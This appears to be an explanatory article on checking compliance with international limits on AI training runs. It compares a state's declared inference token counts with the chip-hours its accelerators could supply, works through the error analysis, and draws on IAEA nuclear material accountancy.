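# Reconciling declared inference traffic against installed accelerator capacity

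## What a state would declare and what its chips could do

Reconciling declared inference traffic against installed capacity is a way to check whether a country is complying with an agreement that limits the training of AI models. The country reports how much work its AI systems did for users over, say, three months. An outside verifier estimates how much work the country's chips could have done in that time and compares the two. If the reported work falls far short of the estimate, the chips may also have been running something else, possibly an undeclared training run. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a plant's records with the material they measure, and they call the difference "material unaccounted for."

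### Chips, tokens and two kinds of work

An accelerator is a processor that quickly does the arithmetic of neural networks, multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, includes Google's TPUs and Nvidia's A100 and H100 in this category, and distinguishes them from gaming cards because they exchange data with one another much faster. Their work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Shavit puts an H100's peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. A chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, regardless of how much work it does.

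Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, typically three to four characters long in English (*Photons = Tokens*, 2026). To produce one token, the chip makes a forward pass, running the text so far through every layer of the model to predict the next token. Using a finished model this way is called inference. It does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define the model.

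Training changes the weights. The chips run text forward through the model, compare its predictions with what came next, and then run a backward pass that computes how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. A big run repeats this update thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. The chips have to share their corrections constantly, so training connects thousands of them with fast links. Efficient inference needs only dozens of linked chips, or a few hundred at most, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

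Serving a request has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the second, decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each step reads the weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic units are often idle. Operators reduce this idle time by batching requests from many users, but utilisation and power draw are still higher in prefill, as Scher and Thiergart note.

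### A busy chip may be doing little arithmetic

Two measures describe how hard a chip is working. Occupancy is the share of chip-hours in which an accelerator is working on any task. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations the model strictly needs, divided by the number the chip could have done at its peak rate in the same time. MFU excludes repeated calculations, which occur mostly in training, where chips often redo a calculation to avoid storing its result. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run that needs 10²⁵. In inference, the numbers of operations needed and performed are normally equal.

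*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), puts the utilisation of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software, so a low figure is easy to misread.

Over thirty days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours and a peak of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the tokens the state declares needed a tenth of that, 2.6 × 10²⁴, every chip could have served users around the clock at an MFU of 10%, or half the chips could have run at 20% while the other half stood empty. The FLOP total is the same in both cases, but only the second leaves chips free for other work, with 3.6 million chip-hours to spare. A training run at 50% MFU, which Baker and colleagues describe as common, would get about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP out of those hours. Two such months would take it past 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI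 Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission.

A verifier who treated all unused peak capacity as available for training would therefore suspect the first state of a training run that it had no chips for. But if better software would have let that state serve the same tokens on half its chips, it could have freed the other half for training. The efficiency that the verifier should presume is probably the most contestable number in the exercise.

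### What goes into the declaration

The agreement bans large training runs, or caps their size, and permits inference. Scher and Thiergart point out that switching the chips off would trivially ensure compliance, but at great economic cost if AI systems are doing valuable work by then. The chips therefore stay on, and the verifier has to tell permitted work from forbidden work inside data centres it already knows about.

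A chip's type is weak evidence of whether it was used for training or inference, because both consist of the same basic operations and most chips that can do one can do the other. Scher and Thiergart cite a case in which Amazon's Inferentia, a chip sold for inference, was used for training. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, therefore calls for chips designed solely for inference, not just specialised for it. Until such chips are common, the verifier needs evidence of what existing chips did.

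Declared traffic is limited evidence, covering only the tokens served, the number of users, and the models that served them. Baker and colleagues describe much fuller declarations, in which organisations would report which large clusters they own and how they used them, including model weights, training data and code, with technical safeguards to keep the contents secret from the verifier. They regard reports of use as far more sensitive than reports of ownership, since weights and algorithms are an AI company's core property. The main attraction of declaring only traffic is that a state unwilling to make those fuller reports might still agree to publish token counts.

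Even a minimal declaration has to define what it counts. It should separate tokens read from tokens written, because a million of each take different amounts of chip time. It should also count the tokens processed on chips in the country, wherever the users are, since citizens may use models that run abroad and domestic data centres may serve foreigners. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, makes a similar choice in its statistics, assigning rented computing to the cloud company that provides it rather than the laboratory that rents it.

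Accelerators also run climate models and other scientific computing that is neither training nor inference, and a state that leaves this work out of its declaration will look as if it is hiding capacity. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a forum draft, similarly argues that an agreement on large training runs needs an agreed way to tell training, inference and non-AI computing apart.

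### The claims a verifier has to check

Baker and colleagues offer the clearest framework for placing all this. They adapted it from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses, and they ask what would have to be true for a verifier to conclude that a state had complied. Declared uses of computing must be true: the state really did run those models on those inputs. Known data centres must be accounted for, so that no large undeclared job ran on chips the verifier knows of. And there must be no hidden data centres. (They add a further check, that declared work has whatever properties the rules demand, such as a passed safety test. An agreement that permits all inference has less need of it.)

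Reconciliation addresses the second claim, but it depends on the first, because an inflated token count would make the chips appear fully used. Verifiers would therefore need a separate test of the count, such as recomputation, which means running a sample of the declared work again on trusted hardware. Reconciliation also assumes the third claim, so it cannot detect a training run in a data centre that is on nobody's list.

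Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that means to cheat will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught. They add that several small violations, such as one in a known data centre and another in a hidden one, might together amount to a large one. They therefore propose setting the threshold for each check lower than the overall threshold.

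Other methods have to support the third claim. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors could watch chip factories, their purchases of materials and the declared storage sites. They would then conclude that few advanced chips are in use at undeclared places, because any attempt to make or move them secretly would have shown up.

### The list of chips

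Estimating capacity starts with a count of accelerators, which would most naturally come from a registry. Shavit proposed one in 2023, called a chip-owner directory. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could then make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the sizes that suit AI training, so monitors could count chips at the factory. A chain of custody would track each chip to its buyer, and the directory would record its unique ID and owner. Owners would report sales and losses, and inspectors would visit random samples of chips to check their serial numbers.

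Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes unique IDs and a registry for state-of-the-art chips the first phase of a proposed Secure Chips Agreement. Baker and colleagues would have states declare their large clusters, but they consider a register of individual chips helpful rather than necessary.

A state's list of installed chips may omit some that have already been sold. Shavit wrote that governments might not be able to locate hundreds of thousands of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5 to 2 million H100s shipped in 2024 alone, though they think inspectors could verify where many older chips are after the fact. An incomplete list favours the declaring state, because each missing chip lowers the capacity figure and makes the same traffic appear to use more of it.

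A verifier still has to convert the chip count into a quantity of work. Epoch AI converts mixed fleets into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. An H100's 8-bit peak is about twice Shavit's 16-bit figure, so the same work gives about half the MFU, and a verifier has to know which peak a published percentage refers to. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in its work on how regulators could check training compute under the AI Act, multiplies total peak performance by the time available and an assumed average utilisation. It treats the result as an upper bound on the size of a customer's training run. A single utilisation figure is reasonable for a bound but awkward for reconciliation, because it combines occupancy and MFU and so does not show whether the chips were idle or running slowly.

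### Where the idea came from

Shavit's 2023 proposal includes a chip registry. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, owners would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would check sampled chips against the transcripts. He estimated that with 10 million chips in the world, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within thirty days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The design relies on catching at least one incriminating chip, so it doesn't require adding up the computation done by all the chips.

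This reconciliation is called compute accounting, a term already used for estimates of how much computing a cloud customer had consumed. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart applied the term to a method in which a data-centre operator shows which work its chips did, has that work checked, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They called this argument non-trivial and deferred to forthcoming work by Baker and colleagues, who published it in July 2025. That version compares declared work with totals estimated from sensors on or near the chips, such as power meters, and reruns a sample of the work to confirm the declarations.

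Official and academic opinion in 2025 was fairly hopeful about the general aim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed the split of computing between training and inference among what verifiers could check now or in the near future, though it warned that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Both were considering audits or special hardware, so neither judgement endorses token counts.

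No published proposal appears to check a whole state's token totals against its whole stock of chips. Compute accounting at known data centres comes closest, and newer work has moved towards finer detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator could later show that its declared work matches it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes resource accounting, but only as a supporting measure alongside evidence about individual pieces of work.

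*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft, goes further and rejects the coarse approach, on the expectation that checking only the shares of computing that go to training and inference would not be enough against covert development or deployment. Nobody seems to have tested this expectation, but the number of chips involved gives it some support. In a country with a million accelerators, an unexplained 5% is 50,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues count a few thousand chips running for several months as large-scale use.

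## The balance of declared work against available compute

A verifier has a count of chips and a count of tokens, and must convert both to the same unit to compare them. The chip-hour is the obvious choice. Baker and colleagues point out that the industry already bills by the chip-hour, and that electricity meters on the equipment powering each server could count the hours in which chips were active.

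### From tokens to chip-hours

Start with one model. If it needs F operations to process a token and the state declares T tokens, the declared work comes to T × F. A chip with a peak of P operations an hour, running at a given MFU, gets through P × MFU of that work in an hour. Dividing the work by the rate gives the chip-hours that the declared tokens explain. The verifier repeats this for every declared model, adds up the results, and subtracts them from the installed chip-hours, together with proven idle time and any other work the state has declared:

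U = H − I − O − Σ (T × F) ÷ (P × MFU)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | Unexplained chip-hours |
| H | Installed chip-hours: the number of accelerators times the hours in the reporting period |
| I | Chip-hours for which the state can prove that the chip was idle |
| O | Chip-hours of other declared work, such as climate models or permitted small training runs |
| Σ | The sum over all declared models |
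| T | Tokens the state declares for a model |
| F | FLOP the model needs for one token |
| P | Peak FLOP of one accelerator in an hour (its peak per second times 3,600) |
| MFU | The share of that peak the chip achieves on the model while it is serving |

To find the most training, in FLOP, that could have been done in the unexplained hours, the verifier multiplies U by P and by the MFU of a training run, which is usually much higher than that of inference.

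F depends on the size of the model. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a common rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which Baker and colleagues also use in a cost estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model. Only active parameters count, and many current models are mixtures of experts, which use a small part of their weights for each token. The rule omits the arithmetic of comparing a token with all the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. It therefore understates the work in long documents and makes an honest state appear to have more unexplained compute than it does.

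P and MFU must refer to the same number format, 8-bit or 16-bit. The MFU in the formula covers only the hours when a chip is serving. An average over day and night already includes the idle hours, so a verifier who used that average and also subtracted I would count the idle time twice, which would favour the state.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that a cloud provider use the same relation in reverse to work out each customer's computing and check the total against the accelerator-hours it billed. The provider is better placed than a treaty verifier because it knows which customer had which chips and for how long.

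F, P and MFU affect the balance only through F ÷ (P × MFU), the chip-hours needed per token. A verifier with a reliable figure for tokens per chip-hour could therefore use it in place of all three. Either method requires knowing how fast the state's chips actually serve its models.

### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which is about an H100 at 16-bit precision. Over thirty days they provide 72 million chip-hours. The state declares 10¹⁴ tokens for that period from a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the month's traffic needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Assume for now that the state proves no idle time and declares no other work, and that a covert training run would reach an MFU of 40%.

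| Presumed inference MFU | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Training that would fit, at 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.4 million | 2.6 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10% | 55.6 million | 16.4 million | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 15% | 37.0 million | 35.0 million | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The declaration and the chips are the same in every row, but raising the assumed MFU from 8% to 15% multiplies the compute that appears to be available for training by almost fourteen. The three rows correspond to chips that produce 400, 500 and 750 tokens a second, and none of those speeds is obviously unreasonable for a model of this size.

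At an average MFU of 7.7%, the declared tokens would take up every available chip-hour. If the declaration is accurate, the true MFU cannot be lower, because the state would have needed more chips than it has. A declaration therefore sets a lower bound on the fleet's MFU, which also helps the verifier catch inflated counts. If the state had declared ten times as many tokens, its chips would have needed to average 77% around the clock, well above the 50% that is common even in training.

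Proven idle time also has a large effect. If the chips sat idle for a fifth of the month and the state could prove it, the idle term I would be 14.4 million chip-hours. In the 10% row, the unexplained hours would drop from 16.4 million to 2 million, and the training that would fit in them would drop from 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2.9 × 10²⁴. An inspector can confirm that a chip has no power. A chip that is switched on and waiting for users is much harder to tell from one that is working, and real fleets keep spare chips waiting for peak hours.

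### Which amounts of training matter

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. The equivalent here is the compute needed for one prohibited training run, but there is no agreement on how much that is.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings extra duties but no ban. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10²⁶. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have set its threshold at 10²⁶. Treaty proposals tend to set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposed thresholds of 10²¹ from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Bilge, 10²⁴ from Trager and others, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI.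 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposed agreements and found bans at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷.

The 10²⁴ ban comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from MIRI that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The draft counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher number. In the worked example, an 8-bit run at the same percentage of peak would double the last column of the table, because a chip can perform about twice as many operations per hour in 8-bit arithmetic.

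The example is ambiguous under the EU threshold of 10²⁵, because the 8% row is well below it and the 10% row is more than twice it. All three rows exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ and would need explaining. The smallest, 3.7 × 10²⁴, is about what Scher and colleagues give for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The remainder would fall below 10²⁴ only if the verifier assumed an MFU between 7.72% and 7.79%, and nobody can justify an assumption that precise. None of the rows reaches 10²⁶.

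The threshold may also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, capping abilities at the level 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today would require a limit of about 10²³ FLOP in two years, and a balance about nine times as precise. Their draft would restrict research on algorithms to try to stop the trend.

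*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU AI Act's threshold to 10²⁶, because the compute used in leading training runs has doubled about every six months. The Act allows such updates but has no formula for them. The paper also reports that existing rules all rely on companies' own figures for training compute, and that no government has set up an independent way to check them.

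### How errors combine

Write D for the chip-hours that the declared tokens explain, 55.6 million in the 10% row. An error of a million chip-hours in H, I or O moves U by a million. An error of 1% in T, F, P or MFU moves U by about 1% of D. For small errors, with Δ standing for "error in":

ΔU ≈ ΔH − ΔI − ΔO − D × (ΔT/T + ΔF/F − ΔP/P − ΔMFU/MFU)

U is the difference between two large numbers, so modest relative errors in them become large relative errors in U. If the verifier assumes an inference MFU of 10% and the true value is 9% or 11%, U is wrong by 5 or 6 million chip-hours, about a third of its value. At a training MFU of 40%, that is enough for about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 0.7 million chip-hours, so to be confident about one, the verifier would need to know the inference MFU to about one part in eighty, even if every other term were perfect.

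When errors are independent, their squares add. Suppose, for illustration, that the chip count is uncertain by 2%, the token count by 3%, the FLOP per token by 5% and the MFU by 15%. These errors contribute about 1.4, 1.7, 2.8 and 8.3 million chip-hours, for a combined error of about 9 million. Removing the three smaller errors would only reduce the total to 8.3 million. A verifier with limited resources should therefore devote nearly all of them to measuring the MFU more accurately.

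Adding the squares of the errors assumes that the errors are random. A state that wants to hide something supplies T, I and O itself and gains from overstating each of them, so those errors don't cancel. Added directly, the four contributions in the illustration come to 14.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Waiting doesn't help much, because a year of monthly balances averages out random errors, but an MFU that is wrong in January is probably wrong in the same direction in December.

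H is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million held by smaller companies and unknown owners. National registers would presumably be more accurate than public sources, but an uncertainty of even a few per cent in H is larger than a 10²⁴ run in the example.

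### Three ways to draw up the balance

Baker and colleagues describe three methods of compute accounting, all of which need sensors in or near the data centre.

The formula above is their simplest method, except that they would count active chip-hours with meters, so the idle term would be measured rather than declared by the state. The verifier then assumes that the state ran its declared work efficiently, divides the declared operations by the product of the chip's peak and a deliberately high MFU, and compares the result with the active hours. They would not trust the vendor for the peak figure, since a chip maker could be colluding with its own government. Comparing the chip with a known one or physically scanning its layers would establish the figure. An agreement that provides only token counts and a chip register can support only a weaker version of this method, without meters.

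A second approach estimates how many operations the chips performed from their energy use, which avoids guessing how fast they worked. The verifier measures their power draw over time, multiplies the energy used by the operations they perform per unit of energy, and subtracts the declared operations. The method is easier to apply to inference, which normally has no repeated operations, than to training, where the verifier must also decide how many to allow.

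The weak step is converting energy use into a count of operations. A chip also uses power to move data to and from memory, and leaks some even when idle. The energy needed per operation changes with number format, clock speed and cooling, and Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training its Llama 3 models. Baker and colleagues think a reading might give the verifier only a list of possible operation counts, each for a different workload, such as a certain kind of training or serving users. The state would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads.

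*FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* gives some evidence of how accurately sensors could measure the operations a fleet performs. It describes an estimator that used power draw, memory traffic and traffic between chips to work out the FLOP of training runs. The median error was 10.4%, rising to about 25% when the experimenter chose workloads to mislead the estimator, and in the worst configuration it missed 41% of the operations. These errors apply only to operations performed, and a fleet serving users performs relatively few. If an estimator did as well on inference, the example state's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would carry a typical error of 2 × 10²⁴, or 5 × 10²⁴ against a hostile operator. A 10% error in the presumed MFU would produce an error of 8 × 10²⁴. This comparison favours the sensors, because the estimator was tuned to training and nobody has shown that it works on inference.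 It still suggests that sensors would help more than a better guess at the MFU.

The third method also counts active chip-hours, but checks each one against the declared work. Each kind of declared work should leave a recognisable pattern in a chip's power draw or in the data going in and out. The verifier runs the declared work on similar hardware it trusts, records the pattern, and accepts only the hours that match, so it doesn't need to know the MFU. Baker and colleagues worry that a state might compress its declared work into fewer hours without changing the pattern, and want researchers to test whether that is possible. Recent results are encouraging. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a monitor fitted to the electric current of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of prohibited training. In *Detecting AI Training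 in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that even a facility-level meter could pick out most simulated runs.

A verifier can mix the methods except for training, where their cautious assumptions can't both be true of the same run. Under the first method, the verifier assumes that the state reached the best possible MFU, which operators usually do by repeating some calculations. Under the second, the verifier assumes that the state repeated none.

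### Choosing the MFU

In the efficiency method, a wrong presumption harms either the state or the verifier. If the example state is honest and its chips manage 8%, a verifier who presumes 15% will suspect a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that never happened. If the chips manage 15% and the verifier presumes 8%, the verifier will wrongly count 32 million chip-hours as serving users, enough for about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

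Baker and colleagues lean towards presuming high efficiency, because then a state can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than the verifier expects. They admit that honest states might be unable to account for all their chips, and they offer several replies to this problem.

The presumed model FLOP utilization (MFU) should be high but realistic. One proposal is to start with the best MFU that operators have achieved in practice on similar models and clusters, using public and private records, and refine it with theoretical models of the hardware. This removes the least plausible accusations, but its proponents say it leaves significant error bars, and the example shows that the balance can tolerate little error.

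They next propose that the verifier could help the state reach the presumed efficiency, perhaps with payment. Helping a rival run its AI better is technology transfer, which will face opposition in any parliament. They think the gains are limited in principle, because training commonly runs at about half of peak already. That argument is much weaker for inference, where a state that goes from 8% to 15% frees nearly half its chips for any use it likes. The balance would improve because the verifier would know how fast the chips run, but the state would also gain a good deal of computing capacity from the agreement.

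An operator may honestly choose to run chips less efficiently to give faster answers, since processing fewer requests together gets less work out of each chip. Baker and colleagues raise this while discussing energy use, and hope that a verifier could confirm it from outside, for instance by using the service as a customer and checking that it is fast. The same check would be useful here. A state could declare response speed along with tokens, and the verifier could presume a lower MFU for faster services.

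Their last reply relies on physical signatures. If the state found a trick that beat the presumed MFU, the trick might change the pattern of power draw, and the verifier would notice that the work did not match its declaration. This is probably the best of the replies, but a verifier with sensors good enough to spot the trick has less need of the balance.

### Fleet size and reporting period

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% MFU takes 6.9 million chip-hours on the example's chips, and a run of 10²⁴ takes a tenth of that. Dividing a run's chip-hours by the fleet's gives the share that a verifier would have to notice, which is smaller for a larger fleet.

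| Accelerators | 10²⁴ FLOP run, 30-day balance | 10²⁵ FLOP run, 30-day balance | 10²⁴ FLOP run, 90-day balance | 10²⁵ FLOP run, 90-day balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 96% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.96% | 9.6% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.096% | 0.96% | 0.032% | 0.32% |

A state with 10,000 chips would need almost all of them for a month to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, so it could not also serve a substantial amount of inference traffic. With a million chips, the same run would take less than 1% of the fleet, which is smaller than the day-to-night variation Meta observed in a single job.

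Shorter reporting periods make only short runs easier to detect. If the state finishes a 10²⁵ run within one month, it takes up 9.6% of a 100,000-chip fleet in a monthly report but only 3.2% in a quarterly one. If the run lasts the whole quarter, it is 3.2% in both. The draft treaty asks for an updated chip register at least every 90 days, which would be suitable for updating H but slow for detection.

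Small remainders also accumulate. In the 100,000-chip fleet, an unexplained 1% is 720,000 chip-hours a month, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. No single monthly report would look alarming, but after ten months the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier who starts afresh each month would never see that total, so the remainder has to carry over from one report to the next.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that monitoring inside declared facilities doesn't really have one, because inspectors and sensors watch each chip individually, which works as well for small banned runs as for large ones. A balance of totals does have a breaking point, and it rises in proportion to the number of chips. With the MFU known to within 10% and fleets as busy as the one in the example, the monthly uncertainty is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for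 10,000 chips, 8 × 10²⁴ for 100,000, and 8 × 10²⁵ for a million. These are typical errors, so a verifier who wanted few false alarms would need a margin two or three times as wide. The 10% figure is also optimistic, since plausible values in the example run from 8% to 15%.

### Are totals too coarse?

Naci Cankaya, who wrote MIRI's system overview, objects in particular to relying on two totals, the FLOP used to train a model and the split of computing between training and inference. He proposes instead capturing evidence that identifies every piece of work, down to a single forward pass.

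He tests aggregates against four rules that rival states might agree on. States would keep their models' written reasoning readable by humans, report AI systems during and after training, run only models on an approved list, and not put those models to forbidden uses. He is plainly right that aggregates can't show whether a state follows these rules. A state could serve exactly the declared number of tokens from an unapproved model of the same size, or use an approved model to run a fraud campaign, and every total would still be correct.

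A cap on the size of training runs is different because it limits a total. Baker and colleagues argue that verifying such a rule need not involve confirming every claim about inference. It can be enough to establish how much compute went to AI development and how much to other uses. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the amounts of compute involved.

The countries with most of the world's 20 million frontier chips have fleets far larger than any in the table, and at that size a month's uncertainty is much larger than both the EU's threshold and that of the draft treaty's ban. The runs that matter may also be getting smaller. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that a single FLOP total doesn't reflect how much more a model gains per operation from reasoning training than from pre-training. It estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's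 o1-high probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The draft treaty's 10²³ FLOP limit on further training covers such runs. In the example fleet, 10²³ FLOP is 69,000 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the month's total, which is too small for a balance based on a presumed MFU to detect.

The objection is too strong for small and medium-sized fleets. A country with 10,000 chips cannot hide a 10²⁵ run behind a month of plausible inference traffic, and a verifier could confirm this without seeing any prompts or model weights.

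A state could make its totals less coarse by declaring tokens separately for each data centre, giving the verifier a hundred balances of 10,000 chips instead of one of a million. A run concentrated in one place would then stand out, although Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites of around 5,000 chips work together. The parties could also shrink H. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else, which could carry tokens but not the constant exchange of data that training needs. If 900,000 of a million chips sat in such groups, and inspectors guarded the cabling, the balance would have to cover only the other 100,000, and the smallest run it could detect would be a tenth as large.

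Changes over time are more informative than levels. If a verifier's MFU figure for a state is wrong by the same proportion every month, the state's unexplained share will be wrong but steady. A jump from 20% to 35% in a month when the state's models and chips stayed the same would need an explanation, whatever the true MFU. New software or a drop in demand could explain it, and the state could show evidence of either.

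A remainder of this sort justifies a question but not yet an accusation. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then look harder at the sites or organisations in doubt, then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, the verifier would demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. They recommend that a standing commission of experts from both sides, as in earlier arms control treaties, handle the early stages.

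Cankaya has a similar worry about his own, much finer-grained system, where a technical mismatch would not reveal its cause. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous indicators, and wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. A token balance needs such a procedure even more, because its remainder will hardly ever be zero. He leaves open whether defeating a slowdown would take one covert run or several, and of what size. The parties would have to settle that first, because a balance that can rule out a run of several times 10²⁶ FLOP in a country with a million chips could not rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP there.

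## Nuclear material accountancy and its record

A token balance will nearly always leave a remainder, which the verifier has to interpret. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem since the 1970s at plants that process tonnes of plutonium and uranium. They have worked out how large a remainder must be before it counts as evidence, and several well-documented cases show how the method has performed.

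### Closing a material balance

The IAEA treats a nuclear plant, or part of one, as an account. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator measures all the nuclear material on hand. The amount that should be there is the amount at the last stocktaking, plus everything that has arrived since, minus everything that has left. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

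If a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,990 kg, it should hold 130 kg at the end of the year. If the operator finds 127 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. MUF is sometimes negative, which means an apparent gain of material.

Whether 3 kg matters depends on the kind of plant. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary separates places that hold countable objects, such as fuel assemblies, from plants that handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. MUF should be zero where there are only objects to count, and any other figure needs investigating. The IAEA expects a nonzero MUF in a bulk plant because scales and chemical analyses have errors, and some material sticks to the insides of pipes and cabinets, where nobody can weigh it.

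Inspectors therefore work out how much MUF the measurement errors alone would produce. They combine the uncertainties of the four terms into one standard deviation, σ. If the errors are independent, their squares add, as they did in the token balance:

σ² = σ²(opening) + σ²(additions) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing)

If no material has been diverted, a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) varies around zero. It falls within one standard deviation of zero about two-thirds of the time and within two about 95% of the time. Repeating a measurement reduces the random error but not the systematic error, because a badly calibrated scale is wrong by the same proportion every time.

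The IAEA also publishes the σ that plants should achieve in normal operation, as a percentage of the material they handle. These values date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing (the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel), 4% for separate stores of scrap and 25% for waste. If the plant in the example does reprocessing, its σ is about 20 kg, so a MUF of 3 kg is unremarkable.

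### The smallest loss a balance can show

The IAEA sets its inspectors goals for quantity and time. The quantity goal is one significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. That amount could be enough for a bomb, allowing for material lost in processing.

The timeliness goal depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA gives inspectors one month to detect the loss of separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

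According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), a critical review of the agency's record, an advisory group of outside experts recommended that safeguards detect a diversion with a probability of 90 to 95% and raise false alarms less than 5% of the time. If the targets are 95% and 5%, the required σ can be calculated from the normal distribution.

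If nothing is missing, MUF averages zero. A normal distribution has 5% of its area more than 1.645σ above its average, so an alarm level of 1.645σ gives false alarms 5% of the time. If an amount L is missing, MUF averages L instead. For 95% of results to exceed the alarm level, L must lie another 1.645σ above it:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

To detect a loss of 8 kg, σ can be at most 8 ÷ 3.29, or 2.4 kg, a little under a third of a significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate, which would raise the multiple from 3.29 to 3.97 and lower the maximum σ to 2.0 kg.

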